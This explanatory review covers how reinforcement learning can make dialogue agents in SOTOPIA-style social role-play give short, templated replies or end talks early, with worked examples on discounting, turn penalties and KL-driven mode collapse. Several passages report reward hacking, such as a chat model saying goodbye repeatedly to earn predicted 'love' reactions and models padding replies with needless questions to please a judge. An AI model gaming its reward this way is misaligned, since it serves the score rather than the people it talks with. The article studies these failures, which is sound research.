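# Collapse into short, templated replies in dialogue agents trained by reinforcement learning, and what turn and word counts reveal

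## What collapse into short, generic replies looks like

A conversational agent is a language model that holds a dialogue to achieve a goal, such as selling a chair or persuading a friend to watch a film. Some developers train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. One way this might go wrong is collapse, where the agent learns to say little, say much the same thing to everybody, and leave the conversation. In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) call this a common failure, but the agents they trained by reinforcement learning became more talkative, so how often it happens is an open question.

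Suppose an agent plays Maya, who asks her colleague Daniel to take her Saturday shift. Daniel says he can't because his daughter has a recital that afternoon. In one version of the dialogue, the agent asks when the recital ends, learns that it is over by three, and offers to work Daniel's Friday evening shift if he will come in at four on Saturday. Daniel haggles a little over the Friday shift, then agrees. In the other version, the agent replies, "I understand. Thank you for letting me know!" and walks off without offering the trade, which Daniel would have accepted.

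Several things went wrong in that second version. The agent ended the dialogue early, when more talk would still have improved the outcome. Its utterance, the text it produced in its turn, was only eight words long. The reply was also templated, meaning it would fit a refused loan or a cancelled dinner with hardly a word changed.

These symptoms can occur separately. "When does the recital end?" has only five words, but it is the most useful line in either version. An agent could also write sixty warm, specific words about the recital and then leave, and still lose the trade. Or it could stay for as long as the rules allow, writing paragraphs about how much it values Daniel's honesty and hopes for something that works for everyone, but never discuss Saturday. Turns per dialogue and words per utterance, the two figures Yu and colleagues used to look for collapse, would not reveal that last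 agent's problem.

### How such agents learn

Given the conversation so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and so to every possible reply. These probabilities are the model's policy, and training changes them.

In behaviour cloning, developers train the model on finished dialogues, held by people or by a stronger model, to make it more likely to produce what the speaker said at each point. Yu and colleagues began this way, using dialogues that GPT-4o had held with itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the replies that received higher rewards more likely. The reward can come after each utterance or only once, at the end of an episode (one complete dialogue).

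A program can't check whether Maya handled Daniel well the way it can check a sum, so researchers have a judge, usually another language model, rate the finished dialogue against written criteria. The reward is based on those ratings.

Behaviour cloning trains an agent to imitate the way its examples talked, including how long they talked. Reinforcement learning doesn't keep the agent close to those examples unless the developer adds a constraint that does. If "I understand" earns the same reward as a counter-offer, the agent has no incentive to choose the counter-offer.

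### The SOTOPIA environment

Yu and colleagues trained and tested their agents in *SOTOPIA*, a text-based role-playing environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to measure how well language models handle social situations. Each episode puts two characters in a shared scenario and gives each a goal that the other cannot see. In one example, a chair is priced at $100. The buyer is told to get it for $80 and the seller to sell it for $90, so at least one has to give way, and they have to talk to find out who will.

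Zhou and colleagues wrote 90 scenarios and 40 characters with GPT-4's help and checked them by hand. They drew five pairs of characters for each scenario, which makes 450 tasks. Each character has a personality, an occupation and a secret. What an agent can see about the other speaker depends on their relationship. Friends, relatives and lovers see everything except the secret, acquaintances see a few public facts, and strangers see nothing.

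The two speakers take turns. At each turn, an agent can speak, make a gesture such as a smile, take a physical action such as putting on music, do nothing, or leave. The episode ends as soon as an agent leaves, or after 20 turns, ten for each speaker. Zhou and colleagues chose the 20-turn limit because people can normally finish most of the tasks within it.

Both rules affect what turn counts can show. The policy can choose to leave at every turn, so training can raise the probability that it does. If an agent never leaves, its episodes last 20 turns unless its partner leaves first, whether or not the agent has anything left to say.

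After the episode the judge rates each agent on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | Range | What the judge rates |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0 to 10 | How far the agent achieved its private goal |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it behaved naturally and in character |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned things that were new and important to it |
| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the tie to the partner improved or suffered |
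| Financial and material benefits | −5 to 5 | What it gained or lost, now or later |
| Secret | −10 to 0 | Whether it gave away something it wanted to hide |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it broke norms or laws |

The best possible score on the last two dimensions is zero, because Zhou and colleagues treat keeping secrets and obeying rules as a baseline. An agent that says almost nothing is unlikely to lose points on either.

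Yu and colleagues gave their human raters a worked example in which Donovan uses good arguments and the offer of a boba tea to persuade his friend Noah to watch a comedy. Donovan gets 9 for goal completion, 9 for believability, 3 for relationship and 2 for knowledge. His secret and social-rules scores are zero, and he loses a point on the financial dimension for the tea. Researchers often report the plain average of all seven scores, which is about 3.1 for Donovan. The highest possible average is about 5.7, because the secret and social-rules scores can't rise above zero.

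None of the seven dimensions measures how long the agent talked, or whether its replies would have suited some other conversation equally well. Believability comes closest, because the judge is told to look for an agent that repeats the other's words for no reason or is too polite for the occasion. But the judge is less reliable on believability than on goal completion. When Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with those of human annotators on about 200 episodes, the correlation for characters played by models was 0.71 on goal completion (1 would mean that the two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step), 0.45 on believability and 0.22 on secrets. Where GPT-4 disagreed with the human average, it more often rated too high than too low. Such a judge could probably miss a templated reply that does no visible damage to the goal.

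Short utterances alone are a doubtful symptom of collapse. The best evidence for this comes from the same study, in which Zhou and colleagues had people play the 20 tasks that were hardest for GPT-4, sometimes with each other and sometimes with GPT-4, without telling them which. People averaged 16.8 words per turn and GPT-4 averaged 45.5. People also got closer to their goals, scoring 5.95 when they faced GPT-4, against 4.85 for GPT-4 when it faced them. Zhou and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 always restated what its partner had just said before answering, while people typically just answered. The sample is small, at 60 dialogues, and some of the gap in length may exist because people have to type. Still, a fall from 45 to 17 words per turn could mean either that an agent is collapsing or that it has stopped padding its replies.

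### Dull replies before reinforcement learning

Dialogue models gave short, generic replies well before anyone trained large language models on social rewards. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) trained a network on about 62 million sentences of film subtitles to predict each line from the one before it. Many of its replies were short but fine, such as "blue" when asked the colour of the sky. But when a person pressed it at length about morality, it gave replies like "i don't know what ethics is", and when asked what it did like to talk about, it said "nothing". Vinyals and Le conceded that the model gave "simple, short, sometimes unsatisfying answers". They saw a deeper problem in the training objective, because people talk to exchange information over many turns and predicting the next line does not train a model to do that.

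In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) asked one such model, trained on 20 million pairs of subtitle lines, what it was doing, what its name was and how old it was. All three times, the model ranked "I don't know" first among its candidate replies, with sensible answers well below. For the question about age, "I don't know" had an average log-probability of −0.79 and "Twenty-five" had −1.64, where closer to zero means more likely.

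The phrase is common, appearing in 0.45% of the sentences in that training set, but its ranking depends more on how probability is divided among replies. Suppose 100 film characters are asked their age. Eight say they don't know, and the other 92 name 46 different ages, two characters to each age. The most likely single reply is "I don't know", at 8% against 2% for any particular age. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that dull replies are all dull in a similar way while interesting ones differ from each other, so a model that picks the most likely reply picks a dull one. In this example, a model that had learned the right distribution would still answer "I don't know" every time if it always picked the most likely reply, whereas drawing replies at random would produce an age 92 times out of 100.

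Li and colleagues proposed to change how the program picks a reply. Write S for the message and T for a candidate reply. The usual method takes the T with the highest log p(T|S), the log-probability of the reply given the message. Theirs takes the T with the highest value of

log p(T|S) − λ log p(T)

where p(T) is how likely the reply is regardless of the message, and λ sets how heavily to penalise replies that are likely everywhere. To continue the toy example, let "I don't know" make up 0.5% of all lines and "Twenty-five" 0.01%. The question about age makes the first 16 times likelier than usual and the second 200 times likelier, so with λ at 1 "Twenty-five" wins. The quantity in the formula, at that setting, is the (pointwise) mutual information between message and reply: how much the one tells you about the other.

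The change raised the number of distinct two-word sequences per word of output on film dialogue from 0.0136 to 0.066, a nearly fivefold increase. Li and colleagues also found that penalising generic replies did not by itself produce replies of a reasonable length, so they added a term that counts the words in the reply. The survey *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) includes that term in both versions of the method it describes. When they added a technique that makes candidate replies differ more from one another, the vocabulary became more varied but the meaning did not. For example, "I haven't a clue" took the place of "I don't know".

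A year later, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) complained in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* that "I don't know" closes a conversation down, and they proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy. They also printed an example of the opposite failure, in which the replies were templated but the conversation didn't end. Two copies of a supervised model, with the correction for generic replies already in place, talked to each other and kept exchanging "See you later".

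An agent that answers "I understand" to everything after reinforcement learning may have learned the habit from its reward or from the supervised training that came first. The networks of 2015 were small and trained on film subtitles, and a modern model may not share their faults. The only way to tell where the habit came from is to compare the agent with the model it started from. Does training on a reward produce early endings, short utterances and templated replies that weren't there before? If it does, would turns per dialogue and words per utterance be enough to reveal the change?

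## Rewards that make ending early pay

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to increase its return, the total reward it collects over an episode. If the only reward is the judge's score at the end, and that score counts in full whenever it comes, a 9 gives the same return after four turns as after twelve, so the agent has no incentive to end early. It does have one if later rewards count for less or each turn carries a penalty.

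### Discounting

To make later rewards count for less, a developer chooses a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The training program multiplies each reward by γ once for every turn that passes before the reward arrives. At the start of an episode, a score of R that arrives after turn T is worth

γᵀ × R

An agent selling a chair might have the choice of taking a fair offer at turn 4, which the judge would score 7, or bargaining until turn 12 for a deal scored 9. With a discount factor of 0.95, the early deal is worth 7 × 0.95⁴ = 5.70 and the later one 9 × 0.95¹² = 4.86, so training pushes the agent to settle early. With 0.99, the values are 6.72 and 7.98, so the agent does better by continuing to bargain. The two deals are worth the same at a discount factor of about 0.969. A developer could easily choose 0.95 over 0.99 for other reasons, without intending to affect how long the agent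 talks.

Which dialogue has the higher return also depends on whose turns the program counts. If it discounts only for the agent's own turns, the two deals come after the agent's second and sixth turns. At a factor of 0.95 they are worth 6.32 and 6.62, so the longer dialogue now has the higher return.

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, used a steeper discount than either of these. They had one model play both characters in SOTOPIA scenarios, with up to five turns each, and trained it on a score given only at the end, with a "turn decay factor" of 0.9. If that factor works like an ordinary discount, a 10 at the agent's fifth turn is worth only 6.6 at its first, so the agent would do better to settle immediately for a 7. Even so, GPT-5 rated the trained model above both its starting model and the agent of Yu and colleagues on persuasion and willingness to compromise.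 GPT-5 had also supplied the training scores, so this is weaker evidence than human ratings would be. Still, a steep discount evidently doesn't have to ruin an agent when the dialogues are this short. With ten turns each, as in a full SOTOPIA episode, the same factor would cut a reward at the last turn to 39% of its value.

The extreme case is a discount factor of zero, where only the next reward counts. Developers get much the same effect when they train a model on single replies, scoring each one without continuing the conversation. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), policies trained this way are known to favour the immediate turn over the conversation as a whole. In the example of Maya's shift, asking Daniel when the recital ends would earn only the reward model's score for the question itself, with no credit for the deal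 it later leads to.

### A price on every turn

Some dialogue systems should be brief. Someone booking a table or checking a train time wants to finish quickly, so a developer can subtract a small amount from the reward for each turn.

Suppose a booking system earns 20 points for a successful booking and loses 1 point per turn. One policy asks few questions, finishes in 4 turns and succeeds 80% of the time, for an expected return of 0.8 × 20 − 4 = 12. A more careful policy takes 10 turns and succeeds 95% of the time, for an expected return of 0.95 × 20 − 10 = 9. Training would favour the first policy, even though it fails four times as often. An extra turn raises the expected return only if it raises the chance of success by more than 5 percentage points. Six extra turns would therefore have to add more than 30 percentage points, but the first policy has only 20 left to gain. If the developer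 halved the penalty per turn, both policies would have an expected return of 14.

This may be what the developer wants for bookings, which either succeed or fail. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a formal version for customer conversations, in which the dialogue ends the first time an outcome such as a purchase occurs. But success in a negotiation is a matter of degree, since selling the chair for $90 is better than selling it for $80. If the reward depends only on whether a sale took place, any penalty on turns pushes the seller to accept the first offer.

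Negotiation rewards can depend on the length of the talks as well as the value of the deal. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) scores the seller with a formula that includes the number of rounds the talks lasted, up to a limit of 12. The researchers fixed the formula's constants before training and never tuned them. Such constants determine how much a round counts relative to better terms, which is hard to judge before seeing the agent negotiate.

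### When only the goal counts

An agent can also learn to end conversations early because the reward leaves out much of what the conversation is for. Suppose Maya spends four turns reminding Daniel of every favour she has ever done him, until he gives up and takes her shift. In another dialogue, she asks about the recital and arranges a swap in ten turns. If the reward is the goal score alone, both dialogues earn the same, although the first may damage her relationship with Daniel. If later rewards are discounted even slightly, the first dialogue earns more.

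A goal score also puts questions at a disadvantage, because a question earns nothing until it contributes to a result. The agent has to learn this connection from many dialogues, including some where the partner would have agreed anyway and others where the agent asked a good question and then made a bad offer.

Training on the goal alone appears to improve little else. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026) took a behaviour-cloned agent and trained it further on goal completion. On the hardest SOTOPIA tasks, its goal score rose from 7.11 to 7.23, while its average over all seven dimensions went from 3.52 to 3.50. The change in the average is too small to suggest harm, and the scores don't show whether the agent's dialogues got shorter.

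### Copying the dialogues that scored well

A developer can also train an agent on its own successes without giving it a reward at each step. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write new SOTOPIA scenarios from keywords about social life. Two models then played ten different pairs of characters in each scenario. GPT-4 rated how well each character achieved its goal, and the researchers trained their agent, a version of the small model Mistral-7B, to imitate the highest-rated dialogues.

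The agent learned from two kinds of dialogue. For behaviour cloning, GPT-4 played both characters. For self-reinforcement, two copies of the agent talked to each other, and the agent trained on the best of these dialogues. The agent performed best when trained with behaviour cloning first and then self-reinforcement.

In self-reinforcement, Wang, Yu and colleagues kept the top 20% of dialogues for each scenario, ranked by goal score alone. Suppose a scenario has ten dialogues, so two are kept. In one, the partner gives in at once and the agent scores 9 in four turns. In another, the partner is stubborn and the agent takes sixteen turns to score 8. The filter ranks the first dialogue higher, although the agent probably showed more skill in the second. Ranking within each scenario keeps easy scenarios from crowding out hard ones, but it doesn't adjust for how readily the partner gives in, so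 the filter can still favor dialogues with easy partners.

Every turn the agent took in a selected dialogue then becomes a training example, including the one in which it left. The agent's instructions give reasons for leaving, such as reaching the goal or losing patience. An agent that copies many short, successful dialogues could therefore learn to leave after a few turns even when the partner hasn't agreed to anything. Long dialogues provide some protection against this because they supply more training examples than short ones.

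The little evidence available suggests that this did not happen. Wang, Yu and colleagues examined one scenario in which one character wants to injure somebody and the other wants to prevent it. They counted an agent as engaged if the dialogue lasted more than four turns and the agent did nothing on fewer than half of its own turns. Before training, Mistral-7B was engaged in two of nine dialogues (22%) in each role. After both kinds of training, it was engaged in all nine. This is a small test, but an agent that had learned to quit would not have done so well. Yu and colleagues later counted the turns of a *SOTOPIA-π* agent as part of a wider comparison.

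A bigger worry is that the goal scores from human annotators fell further below GPT-4's as training went on. The annotators also scored 28 dialogues for each model, all on hard tasks.

| Agent | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| After self-reinforcement | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| After behaviour cloning | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
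| After both | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 as the agent | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

GPT-4 rated the fully trained agent nearly as high as itself, but human annotators rated the agent about a point lower than GPT-4. The annotators did rate it higher than the original Mistral-7B, but the improvement was a little over half as large as in GPT-4's ratings and, with so few dialogues, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059).

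GPT-4 both chose the dialogues the agent learned from and graded the result, so the training favoured whatever GPT-4 tends to overrate. That might include quick, polite agreements that settle less than they seem to. It could equally be something unrelated to length, and the gap alone isn't enough to determine which.

The annotators' relationship score for the agent rose from −0.64 before training to 1.27 after both stages, even though selection was based on the goal and not on the relationship. Their knowledge score, which should reflect good questions, fell from 1.23 to 1.09, a change too small to mean much.

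### Agents that quit, concede or agree too soon

Few researchers have measured early ending directly. The clearest case involves a chat assistant rather than an agent with a social goal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) built a reward model that predicts whether a user will give a message a "love" reaction, then trained a chat model to raise that prediction, once moderately and once aggressively. The word "bye" appeared in 0.72% of the original model's messages, 2% of the moderate version's and 2.8% of the aggressive version's. Both trained versions also ended replies with about half as many follow-up questions as the original model.

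People tended to give a love reaction as they were signing off, so the reward model learned to associate goodbyes with love reactions, and the chat model learned to say goodbye. This explains the behavior without a discount or a penalty on turns. In some conversations, the aggressive version said goodbye at every turn while the user kept talking.

The effect is modest, since more than 97% of messages still contained no "bye". Losing a follow-up question may also matter little if it was one like "How can I help you further?", which is itself a template. An assistant that says goodbye five times in a row can still have a normal number of turns per dialogue, so the turn counts people use to look for early ending might not have revealed this behavior.

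Negotiating agents can learn to agree too soon. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), supervised training taught a model to be selective about which deals it accepted, but reinforcement learning then eroded that selectivity. The researchers blame the part of the reward that measures the agent's gain, because it gave zero both for walking away from a bad deal and for accepting one. For example, if an item is worth $50 to a buyer, paying $60 earns the same zero as leaving. The buyer gains nothing by refusing, and if it accepts every deal, it still collects the reward from all the good ones.

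An agent can also become easy to persuade without being trained on a reward. In *SDPO*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B by behaviour cloning on dialogues in which GPT-4-turbo talked to itself or to GPT-4o. When the agent talked to GPT-4o in SOTOPIA, this training shortened the average dialogue from 11.0 turns to 9.6 and lowered the agent's goal score from 7.70 to 7.53. Kong and colleagues attribute the lower score to the agent becoming persuadable. When it talked to a copy of itself, though, its goal score rose from 7.24 to 7.81. They had also noticed that weaker agents often just repeat their demands, so some of the lost turns may not have been useful.

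In other experiments, training had the opposite effect. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a buyer with a target of $209 for an item listed at $275. Before training, the model opened at $209 and ended up paying the full $275. After training, it opened at $150, turned down $250 and settled at $190. The original model also gave in too soon in a game about dividing items, where it conceded too much after the other side rejected its first proposal.

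The buyers in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) learned to open with very low offers before they learned to argue for them. The dialogues got longer as the two sides deadlocked, and the seller walked away. Turn counts peaked during this stage, so a researcher who started measuring at the peak would have seen dialogues get shorter even though there was no collapse.

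*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) finds that this training helps agents mainly by making them better at completing long tasks and recovering from errors. Their advantage can shrink or reverse when they have fewer turns, which suggests that training had not generally taught them to stop early.

In a related failure, the agent keeps talking but stops gathering information. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) cites work by Laban and colleagues in which performance dropped by 39% when users revealed what they wanted a bit at a time. Laban and colleagues attributed the drop to models attempting an answer too early. Reinforcement learning didn't necessarily cause this, but it may make it worse. *ICPO* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning reduces a model's tendency to ask for clarification or admit uncertainty in conversations of several turns.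 Such an agent could take as many turns per dialogue as before and still miss a fact it needed.

### Removing the incentive, and what that costs

If a per-turn penalty makes the agent end dialogues too early, the developer can remove it, but then the agent has no incentive to stop once it has finished the task. A booking system might ask for confirmation three times, and two negotiators might restate their positions until they reach the turn cap. Longer dialogues also make training slower and more expensive, because the model has to generate every turn.

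Removing a penalty does not help an agent that accepts bad deals. The bilateral trade paper proposes adding a penalty for any deal worse than the agent's limit. It also suggests training in stages, so that the agent first learns to respect its limit and then learns to get the best price.

Raising the discount factor gives later rewards more weight. At 0.95, a reward after turn 20 counts for 36% of its full value at the start of the episode, and at 0.99 it counts for 82%. But a higher discount factor also adds noise, because the final score now strongly affects the credit given to every early turn, including those that had little to do with it. A clumsy reply can get credit because the conversation happened to end well. Jiang and colleagues also found that when the program treats the whole dialogue as one long text, the learning signal for each word becomes more erratic as the number of turns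 grows.

They responded by calculating the credit for each turn first, then dividing it among the turn's words. They also had GPT-5 check every utterance for basic quality, and gave a turn no reward of its own if it failed. Without these and other precautions, training easily collapsed as the model learned to exploit the reward.

Wang, Chong and colleagues go further and reward each turn for the progress it makes. A judge scores how well the agent has met its goal, from 0 to 10, before and after each reply. If the score rises, they divide the gain by the remaining distance to 10. If it falls, they divide the loss by the earlier score. They then rescale the result to between 0 and 1. A counter-offer that raises the score from 4 to 7 closes half the remaining distance and earns 0.75, while a reply that leaves the score unchanged earns 0.5.

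A question can still score no higher than a stock reply. "When does the recital end?" and "I understand" both get 0.5 if the judge rates neither as immediate progress. So when several candidate replies get nearly the same goal score, Wang, Chong and colleagues switch to a different reward. It measures how well the reply carries out a strategy the model wrote beforehand, so a question can get credit if the strategy was to ask one.

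The full method reached a goal score of 7.65 on the hardest tasks, compared with 7.23 for training on the goal alone. The full method also rewards strategies, so the gain can't be attributed to turn-by-turn credit alone. It needs a judge to score every candidate reply at every turn, and Wang, Chong and colleagues found that the judge's scores can differ even for nearly identical dialogues. Yu and colleagues also assigned credit to individual utterances, using a different method.

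Kong and colleagues took an intermediate approach. They found a turn where a dialogue had gone wrong, had the agent continue from there five times, and picked the best continuation. GPT-4o then selected the stretch that made the difference, and they trained the agent to prefer it to a stretch of the same length from the original. In dialogues with GPT-4o, this raised the cloned agent's goal score from 7.53 to 8.13 and brought the average dialogue back up to 10.8 turns. Training the agent only to imitate the better dialogues raised the score to just 7.65, which suggests that it learned more from seeing what to avoid.

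When Kong and colleagues paired bad and good stretches of unequal length (three bad turns with one good turn, or five with three), training broke down and the agent could no longer hold a normal conversation. A stretch of fixed length can also include turns that had nothing wrong with them.

Once each turn has its own reward, the developer has to decide how to combine them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* averaged the rewards over all replies in its multi-turn experiment. If an agent can end the conversation at any time, averaging gives it a reason to stop before a weak turn. Two replies that score 9 and 8 average 8.5, and a third that scores 6 lowers the average to 7.7, even if it was a necessary step towards a deal. Adding up the scores gives the agent a reason to continue instead, because any reply with a positive score raises the total.

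Extra rewards also give the agent more to exploit, as the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), for example, models trained on a judge's ratings learned to ask needless clarifying questions and write implausibly long replies. The policies in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* learned to put several questions in one reply, whether they had trained on single replies or whole conversations.

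## How training narrows replies to a few templates

An agent can keep talking until the turn cap and still give every partner much the same reply. Part of the explanation may be how reinforcement learning divides probability among replies that score almost equally well. Researchers call the result mode collapse, where a model concentrates its outputs on a few of the many acceptable ones. Discounts and turn penalties don't explain the repetition, because they only affect when a dialogue ends.

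By 2025, Kirk and colleagues (2023) and others had found evidence that reinforcement learning improves a model's outputs but makes them less varied. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) concluded that in many common settings the training objective has no varied solution, so even perfect training would end in collapse.

### The policy that training aims for

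Most developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward, partly to keep the policy's text coherent. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as. Jaques and colleagues were already using such a penalty to train dialogue models in 2019.

For a single context, write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of giving reply y, π(y) for the trained policy's probability, and R(y) for the reward. Training looks for the policy with the highest average, over the replies it gives, of

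R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where β (beta) sets the size of the penalty.

To find the best policy, imagine moving a little probability from one reply to another. The average rises if the second reply has the higher value of this expression, and falls if it has the lower one. At the optimum no such move helps, so the expression must have the same value for every reply. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

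where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

When Daniel refuses to take Maya's shift, for example, the starting model gives "I understand. Thank you for letting me know!" a probability of 0.3 and gives 0.1 to each of seven specific replies, such as asking about the recital or offering to work his Friday. The average reward is 0.8 for the generic reply and 0.7 for each specific one. The table shows the best policy at several values of β. The last column converts each policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, into the number of equally likely replies that would have the same entropy.

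| β | Generic reply | Each specific reply | Average reward | Equivalent number of replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 10% | 0.730 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 32% | 9.7% | 0.732 | 7.0 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 6.6% | 0.754 | 4.9 |
| 0.05 | 76% | 3.4% | 0.776 | 2.8 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.0015% | 0.800 | 1.0 |

The agent loses nearly all its variety for a gain of 0.07 in average reward. The effect can be more extreme in real settings. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common, and at that value a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two replies about 2.6 × 10⁴³ times likelier than the other, if both were equally likely before training.

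If all eight replies earn the same reward, exp(R/β) is the same for each and cancels out. The generic reply stays at 30% and each of the others at 10%, whatever β is. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't correct a templated habit learned in supervised training unless the specific replies score higher.

At a β of 0.01, a specific reply that starts at a third of the generic reply's probability needs only 0.011 more reward to become equally likely. If one of the seven earned 0.85, it would end up with about 98% of the probability. That would also be mode collapse, but onto a reply that suits Daniel. Training produces templated replies only if it favours the same generic reply in many different conversations.

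*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that any reply the starting model could produce keeps a nonzero probability. But in the last row of the table, the agent would give each specific reply only about once in 66,000 attempts.

### Penalties and rewards that preserve variety

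Raising β to 1 keeps the replies varied, as the table shows, but the average reward hardly improves because the policy hardly changes. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained on mathematics with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples several replies to one context and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A KL coefficient of 0.04 delayed the collapse of training, but accuracy ended up well below that of the paper's own method, which varies the prompts instead.

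According to *SAGE* (2026), weakening or removing the penalty often produces a wider range of correct solutions, but training becomes less stable and the model may exploit the reward or do worse on its first attempt.

Some developers add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping probability spread out. It works like a KL penalty measured from a starting model that gives every reply equal probability. In the example, an entropy bonus alone would put the generic reply at 51% with a β of 0.05 and above 99.9% with a β of 0.01. The bonus removes the advantage the generic reply gets from its higher starting probability, but not the exponential effect of its higher reward. It also spreads probability over all possible text, including nonsense, which limits how large a developer can make it.

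A more selective penalty might do less damage. *Two is better than one* (2026) tests KL-Cov, a penalty applied only to the 2% of tokens (words or pieces of words) where the policy's confidence and the credit from the reward are most strongly linked. On school mathematics with known answers, plain training stopped improving at step 40, while training with KL-Cov kept improving until step 140. KL-Cov made little difference on harder problems. When the model had no correct answers to learn from, training was stable with KL-Cov and collapsed without it. Social dialogue also has no answer key, although a judge's ratings come from outside the model.

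Another option is to change how the penalty measures distance from the starting model. Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Choice of Divergence* and improved both the first attempt and the best of several attempts on mathematics and database queries. GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that the type of penalty matters as much as its strength and the rewards. They show that reversing the direction of the KL penalty, which many expect to preserve variety, can also lead to a policy with one dominant reply.

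Their own remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. The developer sets a threshold for a good reply. Among the sampled replies above it, the program picks the one that the starting model considered most likely and uses it as an anchor. Every other good reply then gets the anchor's reward plus a bonus for having been less likely:

new reward = R(anchor) + β × (log π₀(anchor) − log π₀(y))

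With a threshold of 0.7 and a β of 0.05, the generic reply in the example is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.8, while the reward for each specific reply rises to about 0.855. All eight replies then have a probability of 12.5%. With a threshold of 0.75, only the generic reply counts as good, so MARA has no effect and the generic reply's probability still rises to 76%. MARA also doesn't identify which of the good replies suits this partner best.

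GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA by asking a model to output either 1 or 2 at random, rewarding both equally. With ordinary training, all but one run collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model had preferred. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often.

The more relevant test used open-ended chat requests and a learned reward model. Before training, the model gave an average of 4.01 distinct kinds of answer. This fell to 3.96 after GRPO and 3.88 after another standard method, with both drops well within the margin of error. The variety of word sequences increased, but a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.193. MARA raised the number of distinct kinds of answer to 4.14 or 4.62, depending on the type of KL penalty, but did not restore the variety in meaning. These effects are far milder than the formula predicts, probably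 because the formula describes the end point of perfect training, and real training stops long before that.

### Why a generic reply can score higher

The example so far assumes that the generic reply earns more reward. One possible reason is that a generic reply is rarely wrong, while a specific one requires the agent to guess something about its partner.

Daniel might have refused for any of seven reasons, all equally likely as far as the agent knows. Each specific reply suits one reason and scores 1.0 if that is Daniel's reason and 0.65 otherwise, so its average score is (1.0 + 6 × 0.65)/7 = 0.7. The generic reply scores 0.8 whatever the reason, so it is the better choice under the rewards in the table. A specific reply would have a higher average score only if the agent were more than 43% sure that it matched Daniel's reason.

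The argument fails once Daniel mentions the recital. The reply that suits the recital now scores 1.0 against 0.8, and at a β of 0.05 its probability rises to about 94%. In SOTOPIA, an agent playing a friend or relative can see most of the other character's profile from the start, so it often has less to guess.

It also fails when a wrong guess loses little reward. If a wrong specific reply scored 0.78 rather than 0.65, guessing would average 0.81 and beat the safe reply. The agent can also often ask a question instead of guessing. A question is as safe as "I understand" and makes a better reply possible on the next turn, so training can favor asking if it credits the question for the later result.

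Finally, a judge that focuses on the goal may not score the generic reply highly, because "I understand" doesn't get Maya her Saturday off. The argument is more convincing for rewards that measure politeness or how pleasant a single reply sounds.

The closest evidence comes from an agent that asked people about their preferences before helping them with a task. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) looked at eight simulated users who had the same medical reasoning task but entirely different preferences, including a doctor who wanted clinical depth and an artist who wanted analogies. A policy trained with GRPO asked all eight about hands-on verification, then storytelling, then error prevention. A version that could phrase its own questions converged on generic ones, which did not reveal what mattered for the task.

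Asking every user the same first question is reasonable if the agent knows nothing useful about them yet. Asking them all the same second and third questions is harder to justify, because the users had given answers by then and the agent ignored them. However, this result comes from one task, and the trained policies were baselines for comparison with the researchers' own method, so they may have been tuned less.

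### Raters who prefer familiar wording

The reward may favour standard phrases. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute mode collapse partly to typicality bias, human raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read. A reward model trained on human ratings would learn the same preference.

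To test this, *Verbalized Sampling* used a dataset in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with the same correctness score, and measured how likely two large untuned language models considered each answer. The likelier answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They described the reward as

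reward = true quality + α × log π₀(y)

and estimated the weight of the bias, α, at 0.57 with one language model and 0.65 with the other, both clearly above zero.

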